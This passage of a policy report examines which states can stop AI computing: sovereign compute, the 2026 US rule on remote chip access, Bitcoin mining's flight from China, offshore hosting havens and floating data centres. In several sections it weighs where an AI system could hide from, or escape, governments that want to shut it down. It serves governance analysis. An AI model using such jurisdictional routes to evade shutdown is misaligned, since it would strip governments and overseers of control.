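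Europe's record supports the argument. The EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for advanced AI chips, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with three American chip companies to supply its sovereign gigafactories. The chief executive of Gaia-X, an earlier European cloud project, later acknowledged that it never had a common definition of digital sovereignty, according to Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*. More data centres may not raise Europe's share of the world's computing power for long. In Europe 2031's main forecast, that share rises to 8% in 2028 but falls back to slightly above 5% in 2031 because other regions are building too.

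Relying on another country for new chips is much less dangerous than relying on it for a running service. If the United States stopped all chip sales to Switzerland, the Swiss supercomputer Alps would keep working until its parts wore out, and Switzerland would have several years to find another supplier. A hosted model can become unavailable in a day, as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, and storing data in Europe would not have helped the company's customers there.

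Protecting against such a loss also takes far fewer chips than competing with American companies. A strong open-weight model such as Kimi K2.6 can run on eight chips, so the planned gigafactories could run about 75,000 copies at once. The services that need level 3 or 4 are expected to hold only about a tenth of government data. A country could therefore keep its hospitals and ministries supplied with AI in a crisis even if most of its companies kept using American services.

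Europe 2031 makes the more ambitious claim that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent with a meaningful share of the world's computing power. That seems doubtful with a 5% share, especially if American companies own many of the sites. Sovereign compute is good insurance for a limited number of essential services, but it won't make any of these governments independent of American chips in the next few years.

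### More sites, and more governments that can close them

In some ways, these policies make it harder for a government to stop an AI system. They add places where the system could run. The gigafactories should be in at least seven EU countries, and a single gigafactory may have sites in several of them. These could be an early test of large-scale training across borders. At levels 3 and 4, the EU's rules would also weaken Washington's influence over the companies that run the hardware. Today the United States might be able to stop an American company's service throughout Europe with one order. If seven independent European operators ran the same open-weight model instead, Washington would have to persuade several governments.

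But each new site is also one that local police can enter. A government that has paid for a data centre knows its address, has a contract with its operator and can find out who uses it. If a Belgian ministry's work ran in a Belgian gigafactory, a Belgian court could have the machines switched off, whereas if the work runs in Virginia, Belgium can only end the contract or ask the provider to stop the work.

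Data localization has a similar effect on companies that own no AI chips in the country. A foreign company ordered to store data in Vietnam must open a branch or office there, which the government can hold legally responsible. Decree 333 also lets the Minister of Public Security order that an information system stop operating if someone is using it against national security. In an emergency the ministry can send the order by email, but the system may start again if no written order follows within 24 hours. The ministry can enforce such an order much more effectively against a server in Hanoi than against one in another country.

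A state-funded data centre is one of the worst places for an AI system to hide if every government wants to stop it. It offers much better protection to a system that its host government wants to keep. If a government runs a model for its army or intelligence service on its own chips, with its own staff and an operator that no foreign court can reach, other states can refuse to sell it new chips but have few peaceful ways to switch off the ones it already has.

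## What power does a state have over AI chips on foreign soil?

A state has no police in another country's data centres, so its power over the chips there depends on the companies involved. It may be able to give orders to the company that owns the chips, or cut off supplies from the company that designed them. The United States can do both on a far larger scale than any other country. In November 2026 it also began to regulate who may rent American chips abroad.

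*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides a country's control over AI computing into three levels: how much of the hardware is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. A country can have a lot of hardware on its territory while foreign companies own the data centres and supply the chips.

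On the second level, the study found that European cloud companies such as OVHcloud have a real role in their own region but are not significant worldwide, according to ITPro. Ownership of the chips is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A similar share, 72%, is on American soil, but the two figures cover different chips, because Colossus 2 is in Tennessee and does not belong to any of the five, while Microsoft and Amazon have many chips abroad.

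Richardson and colleagues studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value, their proxy for computing power. If the same share applied to AI chips abroad, the United States would have authority over either the land or the operator for about 85% of the world's AI computing power (the 72% on its own soil, plus 48% of the other 28%). This total is rough, since Richardson and colleagues call the 48% an initial estimate.

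American companies are most dominant at the third level. Four of the five chip designers that Epoch AI tracks are American. The fifth, Huawei, will produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia alone.

### Orders to the company that owns the chips

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities obtain data that a cloud or communications provider possesses or controls, even if the provider stores it abroad. Investigators generally need a warrant to read the contents of a customer's files. A provider can ask the court to cancel the order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and complying would break the law of a country, such as the United Kingdom, that has an agreement with the United States under the act.

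The act could cover an AI agent's saved conversations, notes and files. If the customer has encrypted them and holds the only keys, the provider may have nothing readable to hand over. According to the newsletter essay *Sovereign Compute*, Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee to keep data stored in France from US authorities, even in a service it marketed there as sovereign.

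The CLOUD Act lets investigators obtain data from a provider but not order it to switch off a service. To do that, Washington can use sanctions or export controls, and the company itself cuts off the service. Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him in February 2025. Microsoft acknowledged that he had been disconnected but said it had never suspended its services to the court.

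A provider can also cut off service without an order. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The company said it had found evidence supporting press reports about the ministry's use of its storage in the Netherlands, and that it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The shutdown required no action by the Dutch or Israeli government. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 had the widest effect of the three, because it applied to every customer.

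These methods work only if an American company can still control the service. If a Singaporean company owns Nvidia chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese company, the US government has to rely on its export law instead.

### How export law follows a chip

American export law covers Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan and may ship them straight to Malaysia. Under the "foreign direct product rule", a foreign-made item can fall under American export controls if its makers used certain American technology or software.

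In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, extended this rule to advanced chips for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The aim was to stop such companies from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). BIS confirmed in May 2026 that a licence was still required even if the company receiving the chips was in a third country, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

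BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. Chinese companies that could not buy chips could therefore apparently rent time on them in Johor, and many did.

### The remote access rule

On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if the sender knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from certain countries. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.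 BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not completely ban renting computing power to these companies.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832, and about 758 H100s reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of about 750 from TechCrunch. About 300 of the newer Blackwell GPUs used at Abilene, or slightly more than four racks, would also reach it.

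This much computing power is enough to run a sizeable AI service but not to train a leading model. At 16 chips per replica, 758 H100s could run 47 replicas of Kimi K2. Running at 30% of their theoretical speed for 100 days, the same chips could do about eight times the computation used to train Covenant-72B, but less than 1% of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. The deal that would reportedly give Tencent 6,000 Nvidia chips in Indonesia involves about 20 times as much computing power as the threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and points out that an earlier American rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

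Suppose a Japanese company has 8,000 Blackwell GPUs in Osaka and starts renting 400 of them to a Chinese start-up. The 400 exceed the threshold, so anyone who knows of the rental needs a licence before sending additional advanced chips to that data centre. The Japanese company also needs a licence for the chips it already has, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the hardware. These requirements would still apply if the company rented out 200 GPUs in Osaka and 200 in Seoul and the two sites shared their workloads as one system, or if it rented all 400 to a Japanese intermediary that used them to train a model for the Chinese start-up.

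Suppliers must also obtain evidence of a data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this evidence, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

A data centre may run "commercial recommender systems" for Chinese companies without this licence if the supplier reports the arrangement. These systems only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the software that chooses the next video on TikTok. Systems that generate new content are not exempt. However, the same GPU can be used to rank videos or train a chatbot, and BIS would have trouble telling from outside the data centre which it was doing.

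The rule also requires a separate licence to send advanced chips, whatever their use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports. The exemption doesn't cover rentals to Chinese companies. Oracle, for example, could import chips to Johor without the country licence, but it would still need authorisation to rent more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance.

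### Dates and legal authority

The rule has applied since its publication on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* and Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) report that it takes effect after 90 days, but that period, which ends on 17 February 2027, is for data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the listed companies and want to continue. Shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

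The new rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to control the spread of advanced chips worldwide, with different conditions for different groups of countries. The Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The repeal removes the export control specific to model weights, but the government can still restrict an individual model, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

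The legal basis for controlling remote access is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority to chips that foreign companies use through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. A company that BIS punished for renting out chips could argue in court that the agency had claimed a power it had asked Congress to grant.

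BIS also says that some of these rentals were already illegal. The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in a listed country. BIS now interprets this to include cases where such a company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has invited companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive ban, since many companies had believed renting was legal. Until recently, BIS was more lenient towards existing hardware. In May 2026 it told genuine data centre operators that its guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

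American policy has moved in more than one direction. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip sales to China itself. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to buy certain chips for use in China while a data centre in Malaysia needed a licence to rent similar chips to the same company.

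### The Megaspeed affair

The rule came during a scandal over Megaspeed, the Singaporean company at the centre of the allegations about diverted Nvidia chips. On 12 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing the rule. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

At the price of computing power in the Supermicro case, the $7 billion would buy almost 400,000 H100e, over three times the 111,000 that Epoch AI attributes to allegations against Megaspeed. The two figures may not cover the same sales, but the difference shows how much the known amount of diversion depends on a few companies.

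Nvidia had already tried to limit rentals itself. Earlier in November it told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. This condition fits BIS's view of the 2023 rule, but data centres that meet it would often break the new one. For example, a data centre with 100,000 H100e that rented 10% of them to a Chinese company would easily meet Nvidia's condition but exceed the government's threshold 13 times over.

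### Who could stop the Abu Dhabi campus?

The campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi depends on both Emirati and American cooperation. The two governments announced the project together in May 2025. The site and its developer are Emirati, while OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt with Nvidia's chips. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to the Emirates, except in deals that involve only certain preapproved parties.

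| Who | What they could do | What would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati government | Cut the electricity, close the site or seize the chips | The whole site, almost at once |
| G42 | Shut down its buildings | The whole site |
| US government, through OpenAI or Oracle | Order the companies to withdraw their models or staff | OpenAI's service, but not necessarily the chips |
| US government, through export controls | Refuse licences for new chips | Expansion, and eventually replacement |
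| OpenAI | Delete its weights and stop sending requests | Its own models |
| Nvidia | End repairs and technical support | Individual machines as they fail |
| Iran | Attack the site, as it has threatened to do | Part or all of the campus |

The United Arab Emirates could stop the campus even if Washington objected, but it is less clear that Washington could do so over the Emirates' objection. OpenAI could delete its weights and end its service there within hours, but the chips would remain intact. If Emirati officials seized the chips and found enough engineers, they could load an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI expected the campus to have the equivalent of 250,000 H100s by December 2026, or about 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. At eight GPUs per copy, these could run about 12,500 copies of the model.

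Washington could still make a strong threat to withhold chips, because most of them have not arrived. Epoch AI expects the campus to have computing power equal to about 2 million H100s at the start of 2028, and seven eighths of that is still to come. The threat will weaken as more chips arrive. China has no authority over the land, the operators or Nvidia, so it would have to persuade or pressure the Emirates.

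### Chips already delivered

Under the new rule, chips installed years ago can need new authorisation if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. Enforcing this abroad is harder than stopping a shipment. A data centre that keeps serving Chinese customers without a licence after February will "face future export restrictions", so the most obvious penalty is losing access to more chips. That seriously threatens an operator that is still expanding, such as DayOne, but a company with a finished site and no American business has less to lose. Its existing chips would keep running, although blacklisting might scare off its banks and suppliers.

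A site that received no new chips would quickly lose its share of the world's AI computing power. The world total recently grew 2.6 times in a year. If that continued, the site would have only 15% of its original share after two years. It would fall behind in training new models long before its hardware wore out, but it could still run existing ones.

### Finding out who is using a chip

BIS mostly relies on suppliers and data centres to check their own customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to this information. Host governments such as Malaysia's do not always have it either.

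The checks also focus on where a customer comes from. If a Norwegian company with no Chinese owners rented 10,000 H100e in Osaka to run its own dangerous model, the data centre rule would not require a licence. BIS could restrict the company by name, but it would have to learn about the model first.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for exported advanced chips. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. The round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the server. At the speed of signals in optical fibre, if a server in Singapore receives the reply within two milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 200 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and would require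 a round trip of at least 26 milliseconds.

This method can only show that a chip is close to a server. A slow answer might come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a busy network. The owner could disconnect the chip, which would look suspicious but wouldn't reveal its location. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from near the server while the chip was elsewhere. Chips already abroad would need new software, if they could support the checks at all. Location checks would be most useful against smuggling. They would do little about remote access, because a chip that ByteDance rents in Johor is where its owner declared it to be.

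### Chinese chips and unwilling hosts

A data centre could avoid American suppliers by buying from Huawei, but Huawei has too few chips to supply many data centres. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies rent about a million H100e of computing power abroad. That is more than Huawei is expected to produce in all of 2026, and China needs Huawei's chips at home. Washington has also tried to discourage foreign buyers. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules.

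Small users would find the switch much easier. At Huawei's average of about 0.6 H100e per chip in 2026, roughly 1,300 Ascends, less than a thousandth of Huawei's production that year, would match the computing power at the new rule's threshold. A determined government could probably obtain that many if Beijing were willing to sell them.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. Possible consequences include import restrictions, further licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. These threats have the most effect on countries that depend on American chips, such as Malaysia, and less on a country that already has the chips it wants and trades little with the United States.

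American policy could also reduce Washington's influence over foreign data centres. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that President Trump has recently talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear whether this will become policy. If American companies sold those sites to local owners, the United States could no longer stop the services there by ordering an American operator to do so. It would have to use export controls or persuade the host government.

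## What happened when computing moved abroad to avoid a ban?

When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, the industry's worldwide computing power fell by more than a third in a month but had almost recovered by the end of the year. The recovery took place partly abroad and partly in China itself. Companies that sold web hosting as a refuge from foreign law fared worse, and most of the well-known ones went bankrupt, were raided or were sanctioned. These are the closest precedents for AI systems moving to escape a government, although AI hardware is much more expensive and harder to replace.

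### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners compete to solve a numerical puzzle. Their machines make enormous numbers of guesses, and the owner of the first machine to find an answer receives new bitcoins. The number of guesses per second is called the hashrate, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is 10<sup>18</sup> guesses. Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and share the rewards. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, used data from four pools to estimate how much mining took place in each country.

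Bitcoin mining was leaving China before the ban. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* reports that China's share fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. The government imposed its restrictions in June 2021, and the world's hashrate fell by 38% that month. Rauchs (2021) writes in *Geographic shift* that the mining pools reported no mining in mainland China in July and August.

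| | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | 2% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |
| World hashrate (EH/s) | – | 121 | 188 | 940 |

The first three columns use the Cambridge data. The last column uses industry estimates from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), which are based on a different method.

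The total computing power used for Bitcoin mining recovered in about six months. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June and 194 EH/s on 21 December, close to the level before the ban. Daily figures swing a lot, so the June low exaggerates the drop. Some miners shipped their machines abroad, and operators elsewhere, especially in the United States, added their own capacity.

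Emigration explains only part of this recovery. Between August 2021 and January 2022, the world's hashrate rose by about 67 EH/s. According to the Cambridge figures, mining in the United States grew by 28 EH/s in that period, while mining in China rose from zero to about 40 EH/s. Gains and losses in other countries roughly cancelled out.

China's recorded comeback included over 30 EH/s in September 2021 alone, which would have been very difficult to rebuild in one month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that many Chinese miners had never stopped and that the pools' data had placed them in other countries. In the same data, Ireland and Germany each had more than 4% of the world's hashrate in August, though the Centre knew of no significant mining in either country. The August figure for China is therefore probably too low, and the figures for some other countries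 are probably too high.

Later estimates are weaker still. The Cambridge map ends in January 2022, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), a survey of 49 mining companies, has no data from China. Papana and Katrakilidis still had to use the old map in their 2026 preprint, *Decentralization Under Energy Growth*. The main current source is Hashrate Index, part of a company that sells services to miners. It says in *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) that its estimates combine pool data with sales of mining machines and data on the software that runs them.

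Hashrate Index put China's share of global Bitcoin mining at 14.1% in late 2025 and 12.2% in mid-2026, or about 115 EH/s. ForkLog reports that analysts linked part of the decline to raids in Xinjiang in December 2025. If the Chinese machines are as efficient as the average in the Cambridge survey, they use about 3.2 gigawatts, more than twice the IT power of Colossus 2. Newer machines would use less. Five years after the ban, one of the world's most capable police states may still have gigawatts of banned mining on its territory. The estimates don't distinguish between mining that the authorities haven't found and mining that local officials tolerate.

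The mining that did leave mostly went to places where it was legal. The United States gained the most, and more than half of US mining was in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky at the end of 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that cheap electricity, available sites and favourable state laws attracted the miners. They didn't need a haven because, although one government had banned mining, several others welcomed it. If the United States had also banned mining, they would have lost their main destination.

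### How Kazakhstan changed its mind

Kazakhstan had good reasons to expect a boom in cryptocurrency mining, including cheap electricity and a border with China. In 2020 its parliament had also legalised mining and created what bne IntelliNews' *Kazakhstan to restrict crypto miners amid power shortages* calls welcoming conditions. Its share of world mining rose from 1.4% in September 2019 to 18.1% in August 2021, second only to the United States.

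Kazakhstan's grid could not cope with the extra load. Electricity demand had been growing by 1–2% a year, but in 2021 it jumped by 8%, or about 1,000 to 1,200 megawatts, which the energy minister blamed on mining. CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan’s Crypto Miners Face New Regulations After Contributing to Power Shortages* (2021) reports that Almaty, the largest city, had a total blackout in July. In September, three months after China's ban, the national grid operator, KEGOC, began cutting off miners, particularly in the south.

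The government then gave KEGOC the legal power to do this. On 30 September the energy minister asked for the right to restrict supply to mining data centres first in a shortage, according to the website of the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan (2021). He argued that miners used cheap Kazakh electricity but made their profits abroad. The ministry dropped a plan to limit the power available to new miners after a public discussion in October, and amended the law to let KEGOC reduce supply to any miner during a shortage.

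Xive, a company that hosts other people's mining machines, lost power at its site about half the time, then 80% of the time, and after a few weeks completely (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). In November it announced that it was moving a mining farm out of southern Kazakhstan (McGregor, 2021, *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned*). Some of the miners who had fled China were now moving for the second time in a year.

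A special charge on miners' electricity had much less effect than the power cuts. From January 2022, miners paid an extra 1 tenge (about $0.0023) per kilowatt-hour, according to PwC's *A tax on digital mining has been introduced in Kazakhstan*. That is about 5% of the median electricity price in the later Cambridge survey. Official registration did not deter companies either. The Block's *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners* reports 146 registered firms at the start of 2022, of which 53 were mining and 82 wanted to begin.

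Mining in Kazakhstan peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. Power failures and a week-long internet shutdown interrupted it in January 2022. By mid-2026 it had fallen to about 15 EH/s, while the world total had grown fivefold. Philpot attributes the decline to years of electricity rationing, compulsory sales of coins through Astana's financial centre and action against illegal operators. The government recently changed course again with a decree that offers tax exemptions and provides for gas-powered mining.

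Other host countries have also become less welcoming to miners. Ethiopia froze new mining permits in 2025, Norway turned against new facilities the same year, and Russia has banned mining in some regions. Iran used subsidised electricity to mine bitcoin and get around sanctions, but its hashrate fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 damaged its grid.

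### Hosting firms that promised to ignore foreign law

HavenCo was the most famous attempt to sell server hosting beyond the reach of other countries' courts. It opened in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime fort off the English coast whose owners claim it is an independent country. It banned child pornography, spam and hacking. Its internet connection ran through Britain. It attracted only about a dozen customers, mostly gambling sites. One of the founders left in 2002 after disputes with Sealand's ruling family, which took over the business, and the service went offline in 2008. No government raided it. Most website owners had little reason to pay extra for a small, poorly connected platform when an ordinary host in a tolerant country would do.

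CyberBunker had more customers, including drug markets and other criminal sites. Its operators took over a former military bunker in western Germany in 2013 and rented out servers there. Because the bunker was on German soil, they were subject to German law. Police raided it in September 2019, and a court convicted eight people in 2021.

A more recent case shows the limits of enforcement from abroad. In February 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company that had rented servers to the ransomware group LockBit. Dutch police then took 127 of its servers offline in Amsterdam, but they had no authority in Barnaul, the Siberian city where the company was based.

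Sanctions alone did not shut down two other firms. The EU sanctioned Stark Industries in May 2025, about three years after it opened, but much of its network continued under a new brand. The United States sanctioned Aeza Group of St Petersburg in July, then in November sanctioned a British company that it called a front for Aeza. That month, Dutch police seized about 250 servers from a hosting firm, and its service went down. The firm had come up in more than 80 investigations since 2022.

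These outcomes depended mostly on where the computers were. Once the police decided to act, servers in Germany and the Netherlands went offline within hours. Companies in Russia lost customers, bank accounts and foreign equipment, but they could keep running as long as the Russian government, which was able to stop them, chose not to.

### How AI differs from mining and web hosting

| | Bitcoin mining | Web hosting | Small AI inference site | Frontier AI site |
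|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hardware | About $2 million per megawatt | Low, ordinary servers | About $120,000 a year to rent eight H100s | About $38 million per megawatt, with buildings |
| Ease of shipping | Easy, each machine works alone | Customers can move their data instead | Weights travel by network; chips may need a licence | Chips can travel, but power and cooling can't |
| Fast links between machines | Hardly needed | Ordinary internet | Needed inside one or two servers | Needed across the site |
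| Tolerance of interruption | High | Low | Depends on the task | Low |
| Number of suppliers | Three makers with over 99% of the market | Many | Few | Very few can deliver enough |

The mining cost per megawatt is Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion for the Bitcoin network's equipment, divided by the network's average power draw of about 16 gigawatts. That draw comes from the Cambridge estimate that mining uses 138 terawatt-hours a year. The AI cost per megawatt comes from DayOne's site in Johor and, unlike the mining figure, includes buildings, but buildings don't account for most of the 20-fold difference.

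Electricity makes up more than 80% of a miner's cash operating costs, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, so miners keep moving to places with cheap power. But for an AI company, weeks of lost work during a move can cost far more than cheaper power would save.

Miners can also stop at almost any time and lose only the income from the time they are off. The companies in the Cambridge survey cut their consumption by 888 gigawatt-hours in 2023 to help electricity grids, the equivalent of switching off all their machines for about five days. Ethan Vera of Luxor, the company behind Hashrate Index, says in Philpot's report that the AI capacity now replacing miners can't yet power down in the same way. An interrupted training run loses the work done since its last saved state, and users leave a chatbot that is often unavailable.

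Mining machines are easy to resell too. Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026) describes a company that offers used machines and a place to run them in Paraguay or Texas. Advanced AI chips are just as portable, but exporting them can require a licence.

Whether a government uses its authority over hardware suppliers matters more than how many suppliers there are. Bitmain has 82% of the market for mining machines in the Cambridge survey. It and its two main rivals all started in China, but the Chinese government did not stop them from selling abroad after it banned mining at home. If it had, mining would have recovered much more slowly. The US government, by contrast, already uses its authority over the suppliers of AI chips.

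### Which lessons apply to AI?

China's failure to eliminate cryptocurrency mining is the most relevant precedent for small inference sites. Once people can download a model, a ban in one country can push it to other countries and leave some copies running at home. A server with eight GPUs uses about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as three mining machines. An operator can copy the model's weights abroad in minutes without shipping hardware, but still has to find available chips, a problem that miners who took their own machines didn't have. Chinese AI companies solved it by renting chips in Southeast Asia, with the consent of the host governments.

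The hosting firms' experience suggests that running such a site as a business is risky. A company that sells AI to the public needs customers, payments and a good internet connection, and governments can interfere through any of them. An organisation that runs a model only for itself is less exposed, especially in a country that protects it.

Kazakhstan's experience applies most directly to frontier sites. The surge in demand that led to its power cuts was 1,000 to 1,200 megawatts, about what the Abilene campus would use at full capacity. One AI company seeking refuge could therefore strain a medium-sized country's grid as much as all of Kazakhstan's new miners did, unless it brought its own power plant. The host could also pressure the company much more easily, because the company couldn't take a gigawatt site with it, while Xive could pack up its machines within weeks.

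The speed of the mining recovery is a poor guide to how quickly frontier AI could relocate. Miners could fill many small sites wherever there was spare power, and their machines hardly needed to communicate. A company training a leading model would first have to build much larger sites.

When many Bitcoin miners stop, the network's software makes the puzzle easier, so the remaining machines find more answers and earn more bitcoins. This gave people around the world an immediate reason to replace the machines that China had switched off, and they didn't need a customer, a contract or a plan to do so. Neither kind of AI site is paid this way, so an AI operator that loses a data centre has to find someone willing to pay for the next one.

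## Could AI run at sea, in orbit or in a legal enclave, outside every state's reach?

Moving a computer to a ship, a satellite or a legal enclave changes which state has authority over it, but some state always does. A ship is under the authority of the country whose flag it flies, and a satellite is under the authority of the country that registers it. An enclave gives a foreign government or foreign law some power over a site, while the host country keeps control of the electricity and cables. So far, hardly any AI runs in such places.

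### The law at sea

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a coastal state less authority the further a site is from shore. Within 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres), the state has nearly the same powers as on land. Beyond that, in an exclusive economic zone extending up to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) from the coast, it has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and installations used for economic purposes, so a moored data centre that runs on wind or waves would need its permission. The same rule covers platforms on the continental shelf, which in places extends beyond 200 nautical miles.

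A ship under way beyond territorial waters is mainly under the authority of its flag state, the country that registered it. On the high seas, other states generally need the flag state's consent to board. Exceptions include pirate ships, slave ships and ships without a nationality. If a data centre ship gave up its flag to escape its flag state's authority, any navy could board it.

Governments have closed an offshore haven before. In the 1960s, pirate radio stations broadcast to Europe from ships and old sea forts. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea now lets any state whose public can receive such broadcasts arrest the people responsible and seize their equipment. That rule covers radio and television programmes and probably doesn't cover chatbots, but governments could agree on a similar rule for AI.

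### Floating data centres

The few data centres already in the water depend on land. MarineLink's *Floating Data Centers* describes a converted 1970s barge in Stockton, California, which many in the industry regard as the first working floating data centre. Stockton is a river port, far inside American territory. Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, powered by a cable from shore. The Chinese company Highlander has underwater data centres close to shore near Hainan and Shanghai.

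Most of the planned sites would also stay near the coast. The Singaporean shipbuilder Seatrium has preliminary approval from a ship classification society for an engineless 30-megawatt barge moored to a jetty, according to the trade magazine Offshore. Hitachi and the shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines want to convert old ships into data centers, starting in 2027 at the earliest. Maruccia reports in *Hitachi and MOL plan to turn retired ships into floating data centers* that these ships would stay in port and use connections on land.

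A ship could be more independent if it generated its own electricity. Maruccia's *Samsung is building floating data centers on ships* describes a 50-megawatt design from Samsung Heavy Industries that could do this. At Abilene's efficiency, 50 megawatts could run about 60,000 H100e. If the ship burned natural gas at 45% efficiency, it would need about 200 tonnes a day, so one large gas carrier could supply it for about a year. However, the gas would have to come from a port in some country, and other states could pressure the seller or the carrier's owner.

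Far from shore, the ship would also need a satellite link, which is fast enough for text. Converge Digest's *FCC authorizes Ku-band service in motion for SpaceX and Kepler* (2022) reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, licensed SpaceX's and Kepler's terminals on US-registered ships in international waters worldwide. Radio licensing can therefore depend on where a ship is registered, even when it is in international waters. The satellite company can also disconnect a customer anywhere.

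The Scottish company Mocean Energy has the plan closest to a self-sufficient site. Its Blue Core units would each supply 0.5 to 1 megawatt from waves, solar panels and batteries, and would connect by satellite. One unit could power roughly 50 to 100 servers with eight GPUs each, and each server could run a copy of Kimi K2.6. Blue Core is still a concept, and Mocean promotes it as sovereign infrastructure for national waters.

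### The law in orbit

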